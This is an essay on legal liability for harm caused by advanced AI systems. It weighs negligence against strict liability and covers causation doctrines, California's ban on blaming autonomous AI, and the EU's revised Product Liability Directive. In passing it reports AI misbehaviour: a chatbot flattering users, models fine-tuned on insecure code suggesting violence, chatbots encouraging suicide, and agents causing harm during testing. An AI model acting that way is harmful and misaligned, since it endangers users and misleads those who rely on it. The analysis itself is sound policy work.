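In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law imposes strict liability for both because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people are careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case and adds a comparison to nuclear waste.

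Weil develops the argument in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished manuscript from July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Weil argues that courts applying negligence law examine marginal precautions, such as another test or a better filter. They don't hold a defendant liable for choosing to carry on a dangerous activity if the defendant does so carefully. But some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". A court can't name a reasonable precaution against those, so the victim loses. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable.

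In the five-source example, even a well-informed developer that fixes fine-tuning leaves $3m of expected harm, because no other precaution is worth its cost. A court that applied negligence perfectly would find that the developer had been careful, so the victims would bear that $3m without compensation. Under strict liability, the developer would bear it instead.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. A court could describe the decision as doing too much of a risky activity or as taking too little care in releasing models, and Ramakrishnan finds the second more natural. Courts already judge such decisions. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also quotes Lord Reid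 in the House of Lords case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

Courts sometimes refuse to question how much of an activity people choose to do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians at risk. Few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent, because society accepts that people drive for all sorts of reasons. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable acceptance of releasing a potentially dangerous AI system whose behaviour the developer can't predict or control.

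A developer would also take a considerable risk by making this argument to a jury. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer whose defense was that it could not reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless conduct. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, likewise expects that jurors may treat a system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

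Ramakrishnan had found no case in which an AI developer responded to a claim over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour by pleading that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. This weakens the prediction that unpredictability will become a standard excuse, but not Weil's main argument. A developer that took every reasonable precaution wasn't negligent, so it doesn't need to plead that the failure was unpredictable. The pleadings also come from a small number of early lawsuits.

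The precedents help victims less than they first appear to. A drug too harmful for anyone to use is an extreme case, unlike a chatbot that helps most of its users. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a woman hit by a cricket ball while standing in the road outside the ground sued and lost. Batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the judges considered the risk too small to make the club negligent. A negligence claim over a rare but serious failure in a useful chatbot could be lost for the same reason.

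Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence law can cover some decisions to release a model, especially if the developer knew of a large risk or could have released the model more cautiously. Weil is also right that negligence law does not cover harm from a remaining risk that was reasonable to take. The practical question is whether developers should pay for that harm anyway.

Weil (2026) again argues for changing the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published in late October, proposing three changes to make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. Practising lawyers have taken up the question too. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

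### Strict liability and the activity level

Strict liability can be useful even when a developer has no idea how to make its model safer, because it can discourage the developer from releasing the model or lead it to release the model to fewer people. Economists call this an effect on the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity a firm does, as distinct from how carefully it does it.

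Suppose the developer in the five-source example expects to earn $3m from releasing the model, the expected harm is $5m, and nobody can find the weak source. Under negligence, a court that knows no more than the developer would find that no precaution was worth its cost. The developer therefore expects to pay nothing and releases the model. If the developer's profit is the only benefit, society loses $2m on average. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $2m itself, so it would not release the model.

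The answer changes if other people benefit. Suppose users gain another $4m that the developer can't collect in fees. The release is now worth $7m and causes $5m of expected harm, so it should go ahead. A strictly liable developer would still cancel it, because it compares the $5m only with its own $3m. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence, which lets a court consider public benefits when deciding what was reasonable.

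Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit other people. In this example, a $4m subsidy would restore the right decision. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that produces such benefits.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not correct decisions about particular features. Suppose a user asks for code that has many innocent uses but could also help someone attack a computer. If the developer must pay for any attack, it has a strong incentive to make the model refuse, even if the government subsidizes the company generously. A subsidy could fix this only if it rewarded the developer for providing that kind of code in those circumstances, and officials would need great expertise to design it. This objection is serious for a foundation model, which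 has many uses, but it would matter less for a release whose dangers clearly exceeded its benefits.

Strict liability can also discourage too much activity if it covers harm that the defendant didn't really cause. Ben-Shahar notes that a carmaker liable for accidents caused by bad roads would not design its cars more carefully, because better design wouldn't prevent those accidents. It might make fewer cars, though. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to compensate people who would have found the same harmful information elsewhere. Requiring proof of causation limits this problem if courts can apply the requirement.

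American courts would struggle to introduce strict liability for foundation models under existing law. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to firms that only sell dangerous things, such as guns. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, also excludes activities in common use, and developing powerful models becomes harder to call uncommon as more companies do it. Legislatures could remove both obstacles.

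### Rane's paradox

Foreseeability also affects what developers choose to learn. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane observes that people are bad at predicting harmful AI behaviour. People can usually guess what another person will do because they share a biology, common experiences and often a culture. A language model may sound human without behaving like a person, and its explanations of its own answers can be persuasive but false. Users therefore can't be expected to foresee a failure. Developers often could with enough time and resources, but they currently have the least incentive to try.

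In the five-source example, suppose the law excuses every failure that the developer did not actually foresee. A developer that never investigates expects to pay nothing. One that investigates and discovers the problem with fine-tuning must spend $1m on the precaution or risk being found negligent. The excuse therefore turns the reward for investigating into a penalty of at least $1m, and the developer's ignorance raises the total expected cost to society from $4m to $5m.

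A developer that did not foresee a failure can still be liable for negligence, because courts consider what the defendant should have known as well as what it knew. If a $200,000 investigation would have exposed the problem, a court could find that failing to investigate was negligent. This works like Ben-Shahar's "expensive foreseeability". But the court must estimate what an investigation that never took place would have cost and found, and the developer is best placed to argue that it would have found nothing.

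Rane wants regulators to require testing and make developers disclose the results. Courts would then judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it could know about the system. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers could overcome these presumptions by publishing thorough analyses of their models' behaviour, having independent testers try a representative range of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can check.

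This would give developers a reason to look for failures, but it relies on advance regulation to produce much of the evidence. Strict liability is a simpler remedy for the paradox in the example, because a developer that must pay whether or not it foresaw the failure gains nothing by staying ignorant of it. In practice, a developer might still fear that its test results would help claimants prove other parts of their case.

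### Defects that nobody could discover

Product liability law, though often described as strict, may also excuse a company that could not have discovered the danger. American lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, and European lawyers usually call it the development-risk defence. The defence matters for AI because developers release models whose behaviour existing tests can't fully reveal.

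In the United States, a developer's liability for a failure it could not foresee depends on the state and the kind of defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* holds manufacturers liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were. For design defects and inadequate warnings, it limits liability to foreseeable risks. A developer could therefore argue that a danger nobody could have discovered at the time of release does not make its design defective. This is a "state of the art" argument, but courts use that term differently. Some mean the limits of scientific knowledge, while others mean the safest feasible design or the industry's usual practice.

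New Jersey briefly took a much stricter approach. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), makers of asbestos products argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold them. The state's Supreme Court rejected this defence, partly because making manufacturers pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to invest in safety research. The same incentive makes finding the weak source worth $1m in the five-source example. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, which concerned a drug that discoloured a child's teeth, the court confined *Beshada* to its own facts but still required the manufacturer to prove that the relevant knowledge had been unavailable. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the party with the training records and test results.

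The European Union's new product liability directive keeps the defence, so a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The European Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent defence in the 1985 law strictly in *Commission v. United Kingdom* (1997). The test includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the industry ignored it. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a developer can't succeed just by showing that it never looked.

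Under the 1985 law, the defence depended on what scientists knew when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and regularly updates it may therefore be unable to rely on what scientists knew at launch. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows member states to restrict the defence further under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg had already excluded the defence for all products under the 1985 law.

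An English case about infected blood suggests how courts might treat a danger that developers know about in general but can't detect in a particular instance. In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had contracted hepatitis C from transfusions. The authorities knew that some donated blood was infected but, for much of the period, had no test to identify which bags. The High Court, applying the 1985 European rules, held that the defence was unavailable because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice could not defend itself by arguing that it couldn't predict the answer about bromide.

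The defence would be more plausible for a type of failure that nobody had yet observed. Before researchers showed that training a model to write insecure code could also make it suggest a hitman to an unhappy spouse, few developers would have thought to test for this. But the test was simple, since it only required fine-tuning the model and asking it ordinary questions. A court would have to decide whether a defect is discoverable when the method for finding it exists but nobody has thought to use it.

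### California's ban on blaming the AI

California bars one version of the argument from unpredictability. Under Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without such a rule, a company might argue that the system's independent decision broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the injury, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does.

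The law does not impose strict liability. A claimant suing in negligence must still prove breach and causation, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that its model acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of harm. Courts may struggle to separate these arguments, because evidence that the model behaved in a way nobody had programmed could support both. Banning the first argument may also do little to change how developers defend themselves, since Ramakrishnan found them relying on the precautions they had taken.

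## Can a victim win without showing which part of the system failed?

California's law stops a developer from blaming its model, but the victim must still prove the rest of the case. In the economic argument for liability, a court only has to measure the harm, but a real court must also decide whether the model caused it and, in a negligence claim, what the developer did wrong. If victims could prove these things only by tracing the failure to the data, the training or the chips, liability would depend on the same knowledge that regulators lack.

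The man who poisoned himself with bromide would have to prove that ChatGPT's answer led him to do it. He would also have to prove that OpenAI was careless or, under product liability law, that ChatGPT was defective. In a negligence claim, he would then have to prove that reasonable care by OpenAI would have prevented the harm.

Whether the answer led to the poisoning depends mainly on the conversation and little on the model's internals. The man's physicians never saw that conversation, but a court could order OpenAI to produce it if the company had kept it. Some victims will have no such record. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack by someone who downloaded a model and ran it privately. The victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what users do with it. The victim's history can also obscure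 the cause, as when a child who was already mentally ill dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

Victims may need less engineering evidence to prove carelessness than it seems. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, argue that negligence cases over self-driving cars would turn into costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan thinks this fear is exaggerated. In ordinary car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate of the whole model line. They also judge careless drivers without understanding the neuroscience of driving. Likewise, a court could examine why OpenAI overruled its expert testers in April 2025 without determining which reward signal made GPT-4o flatter people.

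### Would more care have prevented the harm?

The source of failure matters again when the victim has to show that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose the bromide patient proves that OpenAI skipped a safety test that a reasonable developer would have run. Running the test still might not have prevented the harm. The test might not have included any questions about salt, the model might have answered one well, or OpenAI might have seen a bad answer and released the model anyway.

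Weil argues that it may be hard to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm because AI models are opaque, and that developers should therefore be strictly liable. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or connect it to the harm.

Suppose the developer in the five-source example carelessly skips the $1m precaution for fine-tuning, which raises the risk of failure from 3% to 5%. Three of every five failures would have happened anyway, so there is only a 40% chance that the precaution would have saved a particular victim. American claimants normally have to show that their account is more likely than not, so every victim would lose even though the developer was careless. Proving that the failure came from fine-tuning would raise the chance only to 50%, because the precaution halves that risk, and the victim would still lose. A developer that expected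 this would skip the precaution, and the expected cost to society would rise from $4m to $5m.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when the ordinary rules would prevent a whole class of deserving victims from winning. For instance, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that they would have read and obeyed a warning. Many courts therefore presume that they would have, a rule known as the "heeding presumption".

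*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is closer to the problem of the skipped test. Doctors at a naval hospital mistakenly prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Even if the drug had caused the disease, the normal dose might have caused it too. Guido Calabresi, the legal scholar and by then a judge, wrote in the decision that an overdose is negligent because it makes such injuries more likely. When an injury of that kind follows, a court may conclude that the negligence caused it.

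In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the California Supreme Court made a motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths of a father and his young son, who drowned in its pool. The pool had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how they drowned. The court shifted the burden of proof partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. Similarly, a developer that skips a test leaves no record of what the test would have found.

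Courts went further in the cases over DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Many companies had sold the same drug, and most daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. This precedent is less useful here than the others because it helps a victim who can't identify the company, whereas the bromide patient knows which company made the chatbot but can't prove what better testing would have achieved.

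Relaxing the rules would restore the developer's incentive to take the precaution in the five-source example. If every victim of a failure could recover the full $100m after the developer skipped the precaution, the developer would expect to pay $5m, which it could avoid by spending $1m. A court could also award each victim 40% of the loss, as some American courts do when careless medical treatment reduces a patient's chance of recovery. The developer would then expect to pay $2m, which equals the expected harm its carelessness adds, and would still take the precaution.

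These precedents weaken Weil's objection but don't remove it. Calabresi's reasoning requires the skipped precaution to match the injury. It would help someone whose chatbot encouraged self-harm after the developer skipped its self-harm tests, but not someone poisoned by dietary advice after the developer skipped its cybersecurity tests. Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's version may be unusually generous to claimants, and says courts tend to be lenient about causation when evidence of carelessness is strong. A developer could also produce evidence that more testing would not have helped. Anthropic's evaluations in August 2025, for example, missed the faults that were degrading Claude's answers.

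Ramakrishnan also thinks that strict liability might leave some victims worse off. When it is unclear whether the model caused the harm, strong evidence of carelessness can persuade a judge to let the jury decide. Under strict liability, judges might not hear that evidence and might dismiss more of these cases. Ramakrishnan calls this speculative, and a judge could just as well be lenient toward the victim because the developer holds the records.

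### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts have long allowed some victims to prove negligence by pointing to the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). The older American form applies when something under the defendant's exclusive control injures the victim in a way that suggests negligence. A more recent form applies when accidents of that type ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent.

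The best precedent for a failure of unknown origin is *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She couldn't show whether the bottler had put too much gas in the bottle or used defective glass. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour anyway. It reasoned that neither fault would ordinarily have occurred if the bottler had been careful, and that the bottler controlled both the filling and the inspection.

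A developer that trains its own model and runs it on its own servers is much like the bottler. The developer controls the data, architecture, training, fine-tuning and serving software, so a court could infer carelessness without deciding which of them failed. The comparison is weaker if another firm has modified the model.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win but wanted manufacturers to pay for defective products without a finding of negligence. One of his reasons was that an injured person "can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process as the manufacturer himself is". His view later became the basis of strict product liability in the United States. Many states also have a malfunction doctrine, which applies the reasoning of *res ipsa loquitur* to defects. If a new car's steering locks in its first week and the crash destroys the parts, a jury may infer that the car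 was defective.

The source of a failure can still matter in American product law, which has different rules for different kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is usually a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, and the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. A chatbot's tendency to encourage suicide would affect the whole product, so it would probably count as a design defect, for which many courts require proof of a better design. The compiler fault in Claude arguably resembles a manufacturing defect, since it made some answers differ from what Anthropic had designed the system to produce. Two people who received the same dangerous answer could therefore need different evidence, depending on whether training or a compiler caused it.

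Product liability also doesn't cover every way a model can hurt someone. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Even if it is, the rules generally apply only when a company sells or commercially distributes it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model for its own use as an online sales agent. The model validates a potential customer's psychotic delusions about a brother, and the customer then attacks him. The developer has not distributed the model to anyone, so the brother has no product liability claim. The same gap could affect people harmed by a stolen model or by one a developer gave away without a commercial motive. Negligence law covers all of these cases, so Ramakrishnan wants a malfunction rule there too.

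### The "behavioral malfunction" rule

Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would need no other evidence that the developer was careless. In the weaker version, the jury could find the developer careless on that evidence alone, but would not have to. In the stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer proved it had taken reasonable care.

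Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model could malfunction by doing something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or by violating a clear and concrete expectation of safety. Neither definition refers to how the developer built the model.

The main benefit would be cheaper and more predictable lawsuits. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour could usually find evidence of carelessness if they looked long enough. But the search costs money, and the uncertainty lowers the settlement a developer will offer. Victims may also struggle to find expert witnesses, because many people who understand these models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations depend on developers for access to models, so they have reason not to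 testify against those developers.

One objection to making these cases easier to win is that the public benefits when victims have to search for evidence. Lawsuits over cars have exposed dangerous designs and prompted recalls, partly because claimants had to investigate what the manufacturer had done. A victim who could win by showing the conversation alone would have less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make injured people pay for information that benefits the public, and that they would still have a financial reason to look for misconduct because it can increase damages. The second answer is more persuasive, although it applies less to victims who settle early.

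### A chatbot that urges suicide and one that gets a diagnosis wrong

A chatbot that actively encourages a user to die by suicide would satisfy both of Ramakrishnan's definitions. Deliberately encouraging suicide is a crime in California and many other places, and nobody expects a consumer product to do it. Ramakrishnan reasons that such behaviour strongly suggests the developer either neglected a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. The user's family would not need to know whether the behaviour came from the training data or a reward signal.

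They would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, because the rule replaces only the evidence of carelessness. The inference of carelessness would be weaker if the user had spent hours trying to defeat the chatbot's safeguards.

Now suppose someone describes calf pain to a chatbot, which suggests a strained muscle. The pain comes from a blood clot, and the delay in treatment causes serious injury. A competent doctor with the same information might have given the same answer, and it would not be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person had said it. Users may expect good medical information, but they can't reasonably expect every diagnosis to be right. Under Ramakrishnan's test, the error alone should not be enough for the victim to win.

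The cases differ in how much more often the failure happens to careless developers than to careful ones, and that ratio determines how strongly a failure suggests carelessness. Suppose, for illustration, that half of developers are careful. In a million conversations with distressed users, a careless developer's chatbot urges suicide ten times and a careful developer's does so once. When it happens, the probability that the developer was careless is about 91%. In a million diagnoses, the careless developer's chatbot gets 60,000 wrong and the careful developer's gets 50,000 wrong. A wrong diagnosis, though far more common, makes carelessness only about 55% likely.

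Nobody knows the real ratios. If developers had no effective way to stop their chatbots from urging suicide, careful and careless developers would have similar records, and even a shocking conversation would be weak evidence of carelessness. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule when the behaviour is egregious, because the developer knows how often its model behaves this way and what it tried to prevent it, while the family has only one conversation as evidence.

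The patient with the wrong diagnosis would need more evidence, for example that the chatbot failed to mention that a painful calf can be an emergency, or that the developer ignored tests showing that the model often missed blood clots. The patient could find such evidence without learning why the model missed the clots.

The bromide case falls somewhere between the two. ChatGPT would have violated a concrete expectation of safety if it recommended a toxic chemical as a replacement for table salt, but not if it only mentioned bromide in a general answer about chemistry. Nobody can tell which it did without seeing the conversation.

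### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European lawmakers have gone further than American courts in helping victims who can't explain a technical failure. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), doesn't require proof of carelessness, so victims don't have to show that better testing would have prevented the injury. In some cases it also lets courts presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

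DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice from a legal information service, reports that the directive covers software and that its thirteenth recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. To judge whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, courts must consider all the circumstances, including its foreseeable uses and the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. These provisions do not require the court to identify a faulty component.

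Developers may argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information, which the same recital excludes from the definition of a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a reader had a toxic skin reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The bromide patient could answer that a chatbot's software generates the advice, while a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote. That seems the better view, because the software is supposed to produce safe answers, but the court has not yet decided the point.

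A victim who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For a chatbot, this could include the conversation, test results and reports of similar incidents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a victim who would otherwise receive millions of lines of training records. But the company only has to disclose evidence it already has, so a victim can't get results for a test that was never run.

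The directive contains five presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut:

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The victim shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
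| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| The victim faces excessive difficulty, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If someone died by suicide after a chatbot urged them to, their family could rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions, which closely resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's rule. They would still have to show that the chatbot's behaviour caused the death. If the causal evidence was too complex, they could use the last presumption in the table and would have to show only that a causal link was likely.

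The patient with the undiagnosed blood clot would probably depend on that last presumption to prove the defect as well, because an ordinary mistake is not an obvious malfunction. The patient could not win just by pointing to a rival chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, since under the directive a better product does not by itself make another one defective. Evidence that the chatbot regularly missed urgent symptoms would be more useful.

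How much this presumption helps will vary by country. In Germany, a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so a victim who needs to show only that a defect is likely has a much easier task. The presumption would make less difference in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so victims there might qualify by showing ordinary difficulties. The lawyers doubt that the directive permits this, since it generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or looser rules.

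A developer that rebuts none of the presumptions may still have a defence, such as proof that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. It is still liable if a third party also contributed to the harm, but the court may reduce or refuse damages if the victim was partly at fault. OpenAI would presumably argue that a man who ate sodium bromide for three months was partly at fault.

### What the directive leaves out

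Only people can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent damages has no claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally, and damage to property unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes. A victim who suffers one of these harms can recover the resulting financial losses. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

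The directive doesn't cover money lost without any such damage. If an AI agent makes a disastrous investment, the customer can't use the directive to recover the money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the protection for physical injuries, and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination by a hiring tool or damage to someone's reputation. A person may still sue over these harms under other national or EU laws, but without the directive's presumptions.

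The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This resembles the gap in American product law for models that developers give away. The gap for models that a company keeps for its own use may be smaller in Europe, because the directive also applies when a company puts a product into service. This includes the product's first commercial use in the EU, even if the company never sold it.

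The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected this date in May 2026 from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one. Earlier products remain under the 1985 law, which did not mention software. If a developer launched a chatbot in 2025 and replaced its underlying model in 2027, the parties to a case could dispute which law applies.

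The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the directive doesn't apply directly, so victims also need their own country to have adopted the rules. In September 2026, ahead of the December deadline, Lanphear and colleagues found that only three of the 27 member states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft laws, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps but published no draft. The other five, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain, had made no known public progress.

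The national laws will also differ on disclosure, which may matter more to victims of AI than the wording of the presumptions. According to Covington, Denmark's draft allows courts to order a company to compile information it already has into new documents. Finland's draft lets courts control only how a company presents existing evidence, and rules out fines for refusing. A Finnish victim could still ask the court to presume a defect if the developer withheld evidence.

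### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue under national rules that require fault. According to a Council of the EU draft of the product liability law, the AI directive would set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims. These rules could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, if national law allowed compensation for that harm.

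Its most relevant provision addressed the problem Weil identified. A victim would first have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused it. The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced the output if that was reasonably likely. A victim in the five-source example might have met the "reasonably likely" test, since there was a 40% chance that the skipped precaution would have prevented the failure.

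The proposal offered less to users of general chatbots than to people affected by high-risk systems. Courts could have ordered disclosure only about high-risk systems. For other systems, they would have applied the presumption only if they considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The victim would still have had to prove the breach, so the proposal was weaker than Ramakrishnan's rule.

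The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Tran treats both European reforms as an acknowledgement that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. Only the product liability reform survived, so victims bringing claims based on fault still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament tried to revive the idea in October by calling for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act, which imposes duties and fines, gives injured people no right to damages.

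The new debate also concerns harm before a developer releases a model. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the debate to recent incidents in which AI agents caused harm during testing. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants the new law to cover testing and development too.

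## Who pays when several firms shaped the model?

If one company collects the data, trains the model and runs it, a court can hold that company liable without deciding which step went wrong. Many products have a longer supply chain. A data supplier sells text to a developer, whose model runs on a cloud host's computers, and another firm fine-tunes the model for a deployer such as a hospital. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer's work is then much further removed from the eventual harm than it is with a narrow system, which the developer and deployer often build together for a known purpose. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single organisation controls the whole chain, and users may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

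With several firms, the source of failure largely decides who should bear the loss. The victim doesn't always have to wait for that decision.

### Paying the patient before settling the source

Suppose a software supplier fine-tunes a developer's model to draft medication orders and sells the product to a hospital. The software drafts a dose ten times too high, a doctor approves it, and the patient suffers $1m of harm. The developer blames the supplier's fine-tuning data. The supplier replies that the original model already misplaced decimal points, and both firms blame the doctor. A court eventually finds the developer, the supplier and the hospital liable, and assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the supplier and 10% to the hospital.

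Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1m from any one of them. Whoever pays can then recover the other liable parties' shares from them, which is called contribution. If the hospital pays the full amount, it can claim $600,000 from the supplier and $300,000 from the developer. A dispute over those shares may take years and depend on expert evidence about the fine-tuning, but the patient will already have been paid.

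The two rules produce very different results if the supplier is insolvent:

| Situation | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Hospital pays | Patient's uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $300,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Supplier insolvent, several liability | $300,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Supplier insolvent, joint and several liability | $750,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $0 |

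The last row assumes that the developer and the hospital split the missing $600,000 in proportion to their fault. Without a rule requiring that split, the one the patient chose to sue might have to cover all of it. Either way, at least one of them pays far more than its share. That seems harsh if the supplier caused most of the harm, but unlike the patient, both chose to do business with the supplier.

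Insolvency is a realistic worry. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

American states use different rules. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise, under which a defendant is liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. This would not help the patient in the example, because the only firm above the threshold is the supplier, which has no money.

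Nguyen and colleagues also asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that the system could not legally bear fault, that blame moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on the measure. Under several liability, a victim loses money whenever fault moves to a user who can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their study treated the company behind the AI as a single firm, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a fine-tuner.

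Joint and several liability applies only to defendants who are already liable, a limit that matters more for AI than for most products. An American patient suing in negligence must still prove that the developer was careless. If that fails, the developer leaves the case before the loss is divided. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a model based on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste. Each firm that contributed would be liable for its share unless it could prove otherwise. That burden of proof suits developers and fine-tuners, who have the records, but would be harder on a data supplier that has never had access to the finished model.

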